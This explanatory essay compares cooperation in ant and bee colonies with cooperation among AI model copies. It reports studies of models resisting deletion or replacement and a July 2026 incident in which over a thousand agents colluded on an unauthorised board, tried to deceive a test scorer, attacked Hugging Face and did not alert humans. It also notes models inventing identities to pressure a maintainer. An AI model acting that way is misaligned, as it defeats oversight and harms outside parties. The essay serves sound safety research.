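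Ants can learn to avoid a plant without having handled the bad leaves. Arenas and Roces swapped the waste chambers of colonies that had received treated and untreated leaves. Foragers that had access only to waste from the treated leaves also began to avoid privet. The waste contains both the plant's smell and signs of damage to the fungus, and about a third of the marked foragers visited the waste chamber.

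According to *Long-term avoidance memory formation is associated with a transient increase*, this defence works because the fungicide harms the fungus but not the ants, so the ants are still healthy when the damage appears. A poison that harmed only the ants would not give them this warning. Even with the fungicide, the ants take hours or days to respond. *Communication or Toxicity* reports that colonies of one leafcutter species accepted treated pellets for about 48 hours before rejecting them, and that a study of another species did not find the response.

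### Limiting who shares with whom

A colony that shares food only within subgroups may keep some members away from a poison. *Open and closed economies as possible alternative strategies to resource heterogeneity* describes a test in which researchers gave dyed food to part of a big-headed ant colony and later looked for the dye in marked workers that had not eaten it directly. In the three colonies tested, they found dye in 4% to 26% of the marked workers in one nest and 0% to 38% in the other. Many workers had received none, but in two of the colonies the dye was present in both nests, and a slow poison leaves more time for food to pass between them.

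Storing food can also delay its passage to the queen. *Social, spatial, and temporal organization in a complex insect society* suggests this delay could protect carpenter ants from disease if germs become less infectious while workers hold the food in their crops. A poison that does not break down would still be harmful when the workers passed it on. In Gayahan and Tschinkel's 2008 field study, *Fire Ants, Solenopsis invicta, Dry and Store Insect Pieces for Later Use*, fire ant larvae still contained dye about two weeks after their colony received a single dyed meal.

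Ants exposed to disease can change whom they meet. *The Mechanisms of Social Immunity Against Fungal Infections in Eusocial Insects* describes colonies dividing into more separate groups after some foragers pick up fungal spores. The contaminated foragers keep away from the rest of the colony, and the workers that tend the brood move it farther from them. *Identification of effective spreaders in contact networks using dynamical influence* re-examined an experiment on 11 colonies and found the queen separated from ants carrying the disease, although some infected ants still had long contacts with others. The response varies between species. *Immune challenges increase network centrality in a queenless ant* reports that workers with an activated immune system became more central to their colony's network.

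Such changes could also slow a poison if they began early enough. Ants can detect fungal spores on a nestmate's body before she falls ill, but they may not notice a tasteless bait until it starts to harm those that ate it. By then, those ants may have fed it to nurses and, through them, to the queen. A colony that always kept its members apart would be safer from poison, but its queen and larvae depend on this food sharing to stay alive.

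## What plays the part of relatedness among AI copies

Ants pass food to nestmates because, over many generations, ants with that habit left more relatives behind. AI copies have no such history, although two copies of a model have identical weights, which might suggest a relatedness of 1 and cooperation like that of a clone. In 2010, Shulman similarly expected copies to cooperate, but his argument relied on competition and deliberate design instead of kinship.

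### Shulman's case for self-sacrificing copies

Shulman wrote about emulations, which are software copies of individual human brains, not about models trained on text. Emulations would presumably start with a human wish to stay alive. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

Shulman's argument starts with an emulation, a mind that can be stored as a file. People work far better at their most alert than on average, so an operator could save the emulation at its best moment. For each short job, the operator would start a copy from that saved state, then delete it and give the computing power to a fresh copy. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, a copy could learn the background first, and the operator could then save that copy and duplicate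 it.

Copying would also make it easier to improve workers. An operator could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The operator could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery. Most such changes would damage the copies, but a few might help.

This means deleting enormous numbers of copies. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape, while members of a superorganism would accept deletion, so superorganisms would be more productive. In a market where employers can copy workers freely, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let one lineage outbid the others for computing power.

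Experience might change the copies' values and break up the group. Shulman proposed testing the saved emulation thoroughly, for example in staged situations, and replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. Replacement works much like starting each generation of an animal from a single cell, because changes in one copy are not passed on to later ones.

He also explained why copies might care about each other even if the original emulation cared only about its own future. Suppose A makes two copies of itself, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B can give up one unit of something so that C gains three, A would want B to do it, but B will refuse if it cares only about itself. A therefore has a reason to train B and C to care equally about one another. This could happen in a single generation, without any selection.

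Shulman thought members could have different motives. Some might sacrifice themselves for a cause, as soldiers do. Others might think deletion is no worse than forgetting a day, as long as a nearly identical copy carries on. He cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed, or leaned towards believing, that the person survives.

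### Hanson's objections

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that cooperation can bring huge gains but doubted that shared values are an easy way to achieve it. Successful organisms and organisations share values closely on a small scale, such as within a brain or a firm, and much less across a species or a nation. A mind's values may also be hard to separate from the rest of it. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

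Hanson also argued that constantly returning to one saved emulation would sacrifice innovation. Copies that specialise learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge the copies into one mind. The emulation that is best on average could be much worse at each task than a specialist. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree, before it was created, to a life that would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

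The objection about lost innovation is weaker for AI models than for emulations. A company can train a model's next version on records from many copies, so lessons from different jobs can end up in one set of weights, though some may be lost. Shulman's resets also require no extra work, because every run of a model already starts from the same weights.

However, his argument from competition is weaker for today's models. A company can delete AI copies whether or not they are willing, so willing copies have an advantage only if unwilling ones can resist or do worse work. Hanson's point that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly applies to AI as well. The army ants that Beebe saw walking in a circle coordinated poorly even though they had no conflict of interest.

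Hanson later added that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would agree on values more easily and so could coordinate a bit better. He saw no reason to expect this to unite a whole civilisation. A few thousand copies of one AI model are much closer to that group of workers than to a civilisation.

### Hendrycks on kin selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied kin selection directly to AI. He argued that competition between companies and between militaries exposes AI systems to natural selection, because the systems vary, new ones resemble old ones and some spread more than others. He also argued that kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other rather than be kind to people, because they would have far more kinship with one another than with us.

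Hendrycks wrote that "kin selection only happens when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", which reverses Hamilton's rule. Dividing both sides of rb > c by b gives r > c/b, so helping spreads when the ratio of cost to benefit is less than relatedness. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that a sibling with r = 1/2 can have four more. The ratio is 1/4, which is less than 1/2, so Hamilton's rule favours helping, but Hendrycks's wording implies that helping would not spread.

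The error matters because Hendrycks treats humans and AIs as almost unrelated. Under his version of the rule, almost any costly help would then qualify, and AIs would evolve to sacrifice themselves for us. He concludes the opposite, which follows from the correct rule, so the error is probably a slip in the wording. The sentence would still be wrong if the ratio meant benefit divided by cost, because the correct condition would then be b/c > 1/r.

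Hendrycks also remarked that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, but this describes overall resemblance, which r does not measure. If every AI system ran on the same weights, r between them would be undefined. If several models compete, copies of the same model have an r of 1. But a model whose copies help each other would spread faster only if that help led people to run more copies of it. Companies and customers decide how many to run, and they may care more about price or speed than about whether the copies help each other.

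### Where a copy's aims come from

Relatedness predicts what insects will do because of their history of selection. A model's behaviour comes from training instead, so we cannot infer from identical weights whether copies will compete or cooperate. Such copies can have conflicting aims, where a copy's "aim" means only the result its choices tend to bring about.

Suppose six copies are independently trying to solve the same problem. One has a 60% chance of success and the other five have a 40% chance each. If the first copy stops and gives its computing time to the others, their chances rise to 60% each. To apply Hamilton's rule, suppose that each success leads the company to start one more copy of the model. Stopping then has a cost of c = 0.6 and a benefit of b = 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, so with r = 1 the rule favours stopping.

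| What counts | If the first copy carries on | If it stops to help | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My run succeeds" | 0.6 | 0 | Carry on |
| "My run beats the others' average" | +0.2 | −0.6 | Carry on |
| Number of successful runs | 2.6 | 3.0 | Stop |
| Chance that at least one copy solves the problem | 96.9% | 99.0% | Stop |
| Extra copies of the model (Hamilton's rule, r = 1) | 2.6 | 3.0 | Stop |

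All six copies have the same weights and the same stated goal, "my run succeeds." But the goal refers to a different run in each copy, so the copies have competing interests. A copy aiming to beat the average would even gain by obstructing the others.

Training could produce any of these aims. A common method scores each run and adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. If the first copy stops to help the other five and scores zero, this method makes helping less likely in all future copies, even though the other five did better. In a clone of insects, the gain to those five would contribute to selection for helping, because they carry the same genes as the helper. Trainers could get a similar effect by giving every run the group's total score. This picture is simplified, since training on one behaviour often changes others, but it suggests that how trainers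 assign credit matters more than whether the copies have the same weights.

Even copies with a shared aim need some way to divide the work. If six copies were in the same position and reasoned identically, all six might stop working on the problem, leaving it unsolved. Honeybees avoid a similar difficulty when cooling the nest because workers start fanning at different temperatures. AI copies would need messages, assigned roles or a random choice.

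### Weights as the breeding line

By inference from the biology, a model's weights are most like a colony's breeding line, and its running copies are most like sterile workers, since neither copies nor workers have offspring to lose by helping. A company does not derive new models from its most successful running copy, but it may keep developing one model and drop another, much as selection acts between colonies of sterile workers rather than among the workers within a colony.

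The resemblance is imperfect because companies can train on what copies have done, whereas a queen's genes do not change in response to her workers' experience. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's AI as "persistence without descent". Retraining lets a system keep acquired improvements, which is closer to Lamarckian inheritance than to Darwinian. Rainey contrasts this with a possible future in which AI systems reproduce and vary as independent lineages. Their interests might then diverge from ours, and keeping them aligned could require policing or sanctions, as it does in partnerships between species.

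Selection among copies could return sooner than that, without any change to the weights, if a system duplicates memories or prompts according to their success. Suppose ten copies of a model each start with a page of notes. Five pages contain advice to share discoveries, and the other five contain advice to keep them private. A copy working alone scores 10 points. A copy that shares loses 3 points and gives each of the other nine 1 point.

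In the first round, each sharer scores 10 − 3 + 4 = 11 and each non-sharer scores 10 + 5 = 15. If a program keeps the five highest-scoring pages and copies each one twice, all ten AI copies start the next round with advice not to share. They each score 10, but would have scored 16 if they had all shared. The notes that spread are cheats in the biological sense, since they do well beside cooperative notes and badly when surrounded by notes like themselves.

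The outcome depends on what the program compares. If it scored whole teams and copied the best team's notes, sharing would spread. Starting every copy with the same notes would remove the variation, as Shulman's resets would. Fine-tuned variants, which are versions of a model with further training, raise the same problem in the weights. Like a mutant ant in a clonal line, a variant may be almost identical to the rest and still differ in whatever makes it compete.

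Rainey describes something similar on a larger scale. If a business stored its routines and knowledge in a portable AI system, people could copy that system into new businesses that resembled the first. Market competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successors.

### What counts as one individual

Whether a copy's aim covers other copies may depend on what it treats as itself. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that philosophers disagree about what the individual is. The individual is hard to identify with a particular machine, because successive steps in one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and each machine handles many conversations at once. Another candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation, which is roughly what an AI copy is. David Chalmers prefers the whole thread of a conversation,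 even if the company switches models partway through.

Jonathan Birch doubts that any lasting individual exists, because little besides the transcript connects one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on its earlier internal processing. After Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, has read 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), 64,000 separate channels carry information from those positions to the next. Beckmann and Butlin consider the single-conversation view a strong candidate, along with two views based on personas, the characters that a model adopts.

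Deciding how many minds a group of AI copies contains would not settle how the copies behave, since worker ants cooperate even though they are clearly separate animals. What a model treats as itself is a different question, and researchers can test it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) explores the possible answers and their consequences for safety.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models to say that "I" refers to the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences, with a different answer for each model. Each model learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs that defined the self and what would end it. They filtered out anything that expressed a wish or a value judgement, so the examples did not teach any model to protect itself.

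The training nevertheless changed the models' choices. In one written scenario, a maintainer proposed to delete every copy of the model's weights and replace them with others that worked equally well. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected this 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Those trained to identify with the running instance rejected ending that instance 52 points more often. Resistance rose mostly for changes to whatever the model identified with, and it often fell for other changes.

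Hao and Ho then asked about a second deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences. They also asked whether the model would accept being shut down, with its work going either to that deployment or to an unrelated model.

| What "I" means | Identical deployment is "me" | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
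| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |

The untrained models almost never regarded an identical deployment as themselves, and they accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more often than an identical one. Models trained to identify with the running instance never regarded the other deployment as themselves. Relatedness would be 1 in every row, so it cannot explain these differences.

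A model whose copies accept deletion is not necessarily easier for people to control. The models that identified with their weights usually gave up one deployment if another survived, but they became more likely to resist when a proposal would remove every copy. This resembles a honeybee that dies defending her hive. They also approved making an extra, unneeded copy of themselves 53% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained models. This evidence comes from choices in written scenarios, though, and the models had already learned in training what would count as their end.

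### How models treat their copies

Copies might also cooperate because each can predict what the others will do. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested models in a game in which two players received 10 points each round and could put some into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, but if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10. Even a selfish copy might contribute if it expected an identical opponent to make the same choice.

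Long and Teplica told some models, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. This changed contributions by up to 4 points a round, but not in a consistent direction. Compared with models that weren't told this, most gave less when instructed to prioritise the common good and more when instructed to maximise their own score. This increase largely disappeared for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 after the researchers reworded the instructions.

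In a further test, four real copies of the same model played together, and the only difference was whether the researchers told them so. With instructions to favour the common good, Sonnet 4 gave more when told, by up to almost 2.5 points. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The models are older and the points had no use, but the test isolates the effect of telling them because their weights were the same in both conditions.

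That information does not have to be true. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's preference for itself shifted when its instructions gave it another model's identity. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that labelling agents as members of a group had little effect once being generous meant losing points. The agents still conformed to how they had seen the group behave, though an individual's reputation could override this. This is closer to an ant learning her colony's odour than to an ant detecting kin.

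*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) investigates why models cooperate. A model may help another because it values the other's success for its own sake, because it expects something in return, or because the other will pursue the same goals. When interests diverge, a copy that values its group should keep helping, while a copy that helps only because the goals match should stop.

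In their simulation, each model earned credits and paid 10 per round to keep running. If its balance fell below zero, the simulation shut it down permanently. The model chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own when that model was described as "your own continuation", "a fork of you" or a different model with similar goals. It valued them less when the other model was described as a copy with the same weights but a different history. Similar goals therefore counted for more than identical weights, which is the reverse of what we would expect if weights worked like genes.

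In another test, Sol had 9 credits and could either earn the 1 credit it needed to survive or let the other model earn 10,000. It usually gave up its own survival when the other model was called a "continuation" but almost never when it was called a "fork", although the descriptions differed only in that word and both specified the same weights and context. Sol was also more generous with credits when future partners would see its decisions, which suggests that reputation mattered too.

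Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, whether or not it was a copy. The main exception was a model that had spent its spare resources on video games. Fable was more willing to let the simulation shut that model down. Fable began to favour its own copies when the instructions described a repeated evaluation that rewarded average earnings over many runs. That fits the idea of cooperating with the most predictable partner. Sol and a third model, GLM 5.3, became more selfish under the same instructions.

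Perrault and Wilder caution that current models do not have firm dispositions in this area and that changes in wording can greatly alter their behaviour. The models may also have recognised the simulation as a test. GLM mentioned that it might be one in 19% of its ordinary responses, and other models may have noticed without saying so. Motives are also uncertain outside the laboratory. Perrault and Wilder point out that when OpenAI's agents seemed to give up their own chances of success for the group in July 2026, the public evidence did not show whether the agents valued the group itself or were using it to pursue other goals.

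## How AI copies cooperated in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI found each other and began to work together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. An agent is an AI copy that can run programs and carry out many steps on its own. The agents' joint work grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had arranged their cooperation, whereas in experiments on cooperation between models, researchers choose the partners and tell each model who they are.

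Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the cooperation in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

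### How the agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and submit a string of characters hidden inside. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a budget that limited how long it could run. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved through the specified weakness. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), a Hungarian retrospective, adds that training had taught these models never to give up.

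All the agents downloaded software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the store to ask the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

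Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active during the main phase of the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them took part in the attack, though some only briefly. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Work that resembled a colony's

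About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. The new agent had a much larger budget, so the founder reasoned that it could "take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. A copy's findings are normally lost when its run ends, but here the copies saved them for each other.

The successor split the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. During the attack, agents specialised in particular jobs, which they called lanes. Agents with identical tasks also formed teams.

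Useful habits spread by imitation. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. Five hours later, another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. This second mailbox gradually came into use, and other agents set up their own. At least one of them clearly copied a mailbox it had just seen.

The board may have grown through the kind of feedback that establishes an ant trail. Some agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but the later one soon became much more popular. A board with more messages is more useful to newcomers, who then add more, so a small early advantage could have determined which board became more popular. Wijk and colleagues do not give a reason, and the later board may instead have been easier to use.

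Like ants on a false trail, the agents also put much joint effort into a mistake. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and disqualify them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, OpenAI reports that this work did not improve the agents' scores.

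### Agents with little left to lose

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent trying them. In one early case, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash its own system, announced it to the board and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes while volunteers were trying a risky technique on themselves. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiments caused the seven agents to stop.

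Other agents set up experiments whose results would reach the board only after their own runs had ended. One noted in its reasoning that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic. But the agent that first proposed these experiments withdrew from its own minutes before finishing, having decided that the risk of failing its task outweighed what the others might learn.

Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed. An agent that had seen the answer to its task by improper means believed the scorer would disqualify it, which the agents called being "poisoned". The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part in risky experiments. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told the reluctant agent that it was disqualified anyway, that the result would save "hundreds" and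 that it should keep its promise. The agent seems to have gone ahead, though the investigators were not certain.

A version of Hamilton's rule helps to show how much altruism such a choice requires. Let c be the chance of success that an agent believes it is giving up, b the total it expects to add to other agents' chances, and v the weight that its choices give to another agent's success compared with its own. It should volunteer if

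vb > c

Suppose an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each, so b is 0.3. An agent with a 40% chance of passing should accept only if v is above 1.33, which means valuing the others more than itself. An agent that puts its own chance at 1% should accept if v is above 0.03. A sacrifice by a "poisoned" agent is therefore evidence of only slight concern for the others. The recruiter's arguments would also have affected both sides of the inequality, because being disqualified makes c small and saving hundreds makes b large.

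Both arguments depended on the mistake about the scorer. A "poisoned" agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had, so it was giving up far more than it thought. The other agents also did not need the information.

The agents' choice of volunteers has a parallel among insects. Workers usually begin with jobs inside the nest and take on foraging and defence later in life. *Increased Risk Proneness or Social Withdrawal?* explains that putting off dangerous work raises workers' average lifespan, which benefits the colony. If a worker who could live for ten weeks dies on a dangerous job after one week, the colony loses nine weeks of her labour, compared with one week if she dies after nine.

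Researchers have shortened workers' lives to test whether the time a worker has left affects her behaviour, separately from her age. Ants and honeybees that they poisoned, injured or infected began foraging earlier than usual. Dawid Moroń and colleagues found that ants with shortened lives were also more willing to forage in risky conditions. In *Age and attitude*, honeybees that researchers had injured, anaesthetised or infected were readier to respond to an unfamiliar odour as if it meant food, while bees with longer life expectancies were more cautious. The caution of the longer-lived bees makes it less likely that the stress of treatment alone explains the other bees' readiness to respond.

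A worker ant close to death is a smaller loss to her colony, but she is not always more helpful or more willing to take risks for her nestmates. *Life expectancy in ants explains variation in helpfulness regardless of phylogenetic relatedness* describes badly injured *Megaponera analis* ants that ignored their nestmates and resisted being carried home. It also reports that longer-lived ant species were more likely to rescue nestmates. In *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help*, foragers with less time to live received less help from others.

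The AI agents most resemble the insects in what an individual stands to lose. An agent near the end of its budget, like an old forager, has little future work to give up. But insects change jobs without anyone persuading them, and budget was not the only thing that mattered to the agents. One agent with a very large budget left worried about giving up its chance of success. After others urged it on, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

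### Orders, quarrels and false names

An ant or honeybee colony organises its work without anyone giving orders, but the agents relied heavily on coordinators. Wijk and colleagues identified the 11 most important coordinators of the attack, and all had stopped running by early on 12 July. Activity on the board then dropped sharply. The loss of the coordinators may have contributed, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down.

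The agents often coordinated badly. The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared files and tools, but not all of them obeyed. One agent found that somebody had changed its work despite a HOLD and suspected a "reckless or malign" colleague. Another gave the group only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then took the silence as permission.

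In other cases, the agents handled a disagreement or an absence sensibly. One team had agreed that one member would control a shared file. When the file disappeared and that member did not answer, a teammate looked up how the group had dealt with a similar case, announced a countdown during which others could object, and then replaced the file. When the absent member returned, it thanked the teammate.

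Agents could also post under any name. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages digitally, which let others check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. Unlike an ant's odour, which identifies her colony but not which member she is, a signature identified a particular agent without proving that it belonged to the group.

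A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Agents that recognised something was wrong also rarely stopped. One did recognise the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real person through an account that the agents had no right to use, and the agent that had proposed it complied. Nobody had asked these agents to watch one another, so we cannot tell how well copies with that job would have done it.

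### Whether models recognise their own output

If AI copies favour each other because they are copies, they need a way to recognise each other. Research on whether models can recognise their own writing is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three earlier studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent distinguish their own text from text by people or other models, and that further training greatly improved this ability. Models that were better at this also tended to prefer their own answers. Laine and colleagues found that some models did better than chance. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because models chose the answer that seemed best regardless of who had written it.

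*Know Thyself?* (2025) found that AI models were poor at recognizing their own writing. When asked whether they had written a text, most models rarely said yes and scored below 90%, the accuracy a model could get by always saying no if only one text in ten were its own. They did little better than guessing when asked which of ten models had written a text.

In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a model has to distinguish its own continuation of a short passage from the original human author's. A model could pass by telling AI writing from human writing, even if it couldn't tell its own writing from another model's. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues in which a small Llama model recognised its own text after training as an assistant, but the version without that training did poorly. The researchers could also make the model claim or deny having written a text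 by altering its internal activity, so a model's claims about authorship are not always reliable.

Models may also react to their own text without being able to identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next words. Entropy was lower after a model's own text than after another model's, even when the researchers told both to write as the same character, such as a pirate. This could simply be because a model's own style is easier for it to continue.

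The agents on the message board understood one another's very terse messages surprisingly well. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But their mutual understanding doesn't show that an agent knew it was talking to a copy or helped for that reason. Many agents named themselves after their tasks and called an agent with the same task an "exact duplicate". The founder chose its successor because it had the same task and a larger budget, and it could know both without recognising the other agent's writing.

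### Why the agents helped each other

Most of the agents had the same goal. Any agent with an impossible task would benefit from a general way to deceive the scorer, and telling others about a discovery took very little effort. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

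| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared tools or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or the division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the software that agents had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

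A common aim explains most of this cooperation, and perhaps why the investigators noticed no free-riding. Agents preferred work that would also help with their own tasks, but they did not seem to leave the general work to others. A common aim does not explain why an agent would run an experiment whose results would arrive after its own run had ended. An agent that wants the whole group to get past the scorer behaves like one that wants only its own run to pass, until helping the group means giving up its own chance.

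A reader who replied to *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggested that the agents helped in the hope of getting help back. Some did make explicit bargains, including two agents that each ran a program to protect the other's work. But such trades were a very small part of the board's activity, and nobody could repay an agent that was about to stop running. An agent might still have followed a general habit of returning favours without working out whether it would benefit this time.

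These habits may plausibly have come from training for teamwork. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations. OpenAI says that a fraction of its training and evaluation runs let models delegate work to other agents. An agent trained this way might treat a request on the board much like an instruction from a legitimate partner, which would fit how readily agents accepted assignments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, the company lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate the idea because OpenAI's training was outside the agreed scope.

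Unintended lessons from training may also have contributed. Researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and OpenAI was training new models at the time. If an agent earned a reward after reading a useful message, training would make reading the board more common. Rewards for individual success would not directly encourage an agent to post messages that helped only others, but they could do so indirectly if agents that answered questions also got more answers to their own.

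*When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that the agents came to see themselves as parts of a group. Some called the group a "swarm" or a "collective". In this account, an agent that picked up the idea from the board would imitate others, accept assignments from them and spread the idea further. Agents sometimes gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, and TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* says that reading the board made some of them more willing to take risks. But an agent can imitate others without considering itself part of a group, and "swarm" may have been just a convenient word for a large number of agents.

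The essay suggests checking whether such language became more common over time, and whether the agents that used it most also deferred most to the group. Its author had only short extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had the full transcripts but did not report either comparison, so this explanation remains largely untested.

A common aim best explains how many agents joined, and training best explains how easily they took orders. The sacrifices are harder to explain, but because the agents believed they had little to lose, even a weak tendency to help could have been enough.

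### Copies of a second model

Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined a cooperating group made up mostly of copies of another model, so agents can join such a group without sharing its weights. Wijk and colleagues do not compare how agents treated copies of their own model with how they treated copies of the other. That comparison would be the closest equivalent to testing for kin preference in insects.

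The two models may not have been equally willing to attack. The investigators' main set of transcripts from agents that used the board contained 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, about 29% of the Sol agents on the board (35) attacked, compared with about 62% of the research model's agents. These are rough estimates from rounded numbers, and Sol agents may have been running at different times or with smaller budgets. Any real difference could also come from training, since the research model was unusually persistent.

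The same company made Sol and the other model, so they may have learned similar habits of reasoning and teamwork, which makes Sol less of a stranger than an unrelated ant would be. Their cooperation suggests that models don't need identical weights to cooperate, but it doesn't count against the broader idea that similar models cooperate more easily. A better test would put models from several companies on the same kind of board, give some of them the same task and others different tasks, and vary the information each has about its partners.

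People already get agents with different owners to cooperate. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face runs online spaces where users can add their own agents, which then coordinate through a shared message board. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was therefore "not so surprised" that OpenAI's agents had worked together. Users of those spaces want their agents to collaborate, but OpenAI's agents did so without being asked.

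### How far the evidence goes

The incident was a single event in unusual conditions, with many impossible tasks, very persistent models and a shared channel that OpenAI had overlooked. The investigators selected most of the transcripts because the agents had used the board. At least 20,000 agents were launched, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of the total. Most of the others may never have found the board, so their absence does not show that they declined to cooperate. The 90% participation rate is for agents that had already spent hours on the board, and we cannot assume that a typical copy would have been as willing.

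AI systems also did most of the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and too readily adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, which could make the cooperation look more impressive or better intentioned than it was. The investigators did not have time to carefully check how the 100 agents' reasons had been classified.

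The evidence for what the agents did is stronger than the evidence for why they did it. The messages survive, and when investigators traced 100 chosen at random, they linked 99 to an agent in their transcripts. The agents' written reasons are weaker evidence, because a model's reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced its choice.

Later reports have added little about why the agents cooperated. Qubit's retrospective, from November 2026, relies mainly on the August investigation. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model sent a false tip to the police, and in the other, a model invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. In both cases, the model was pursuing its own task rather than helping other copies.
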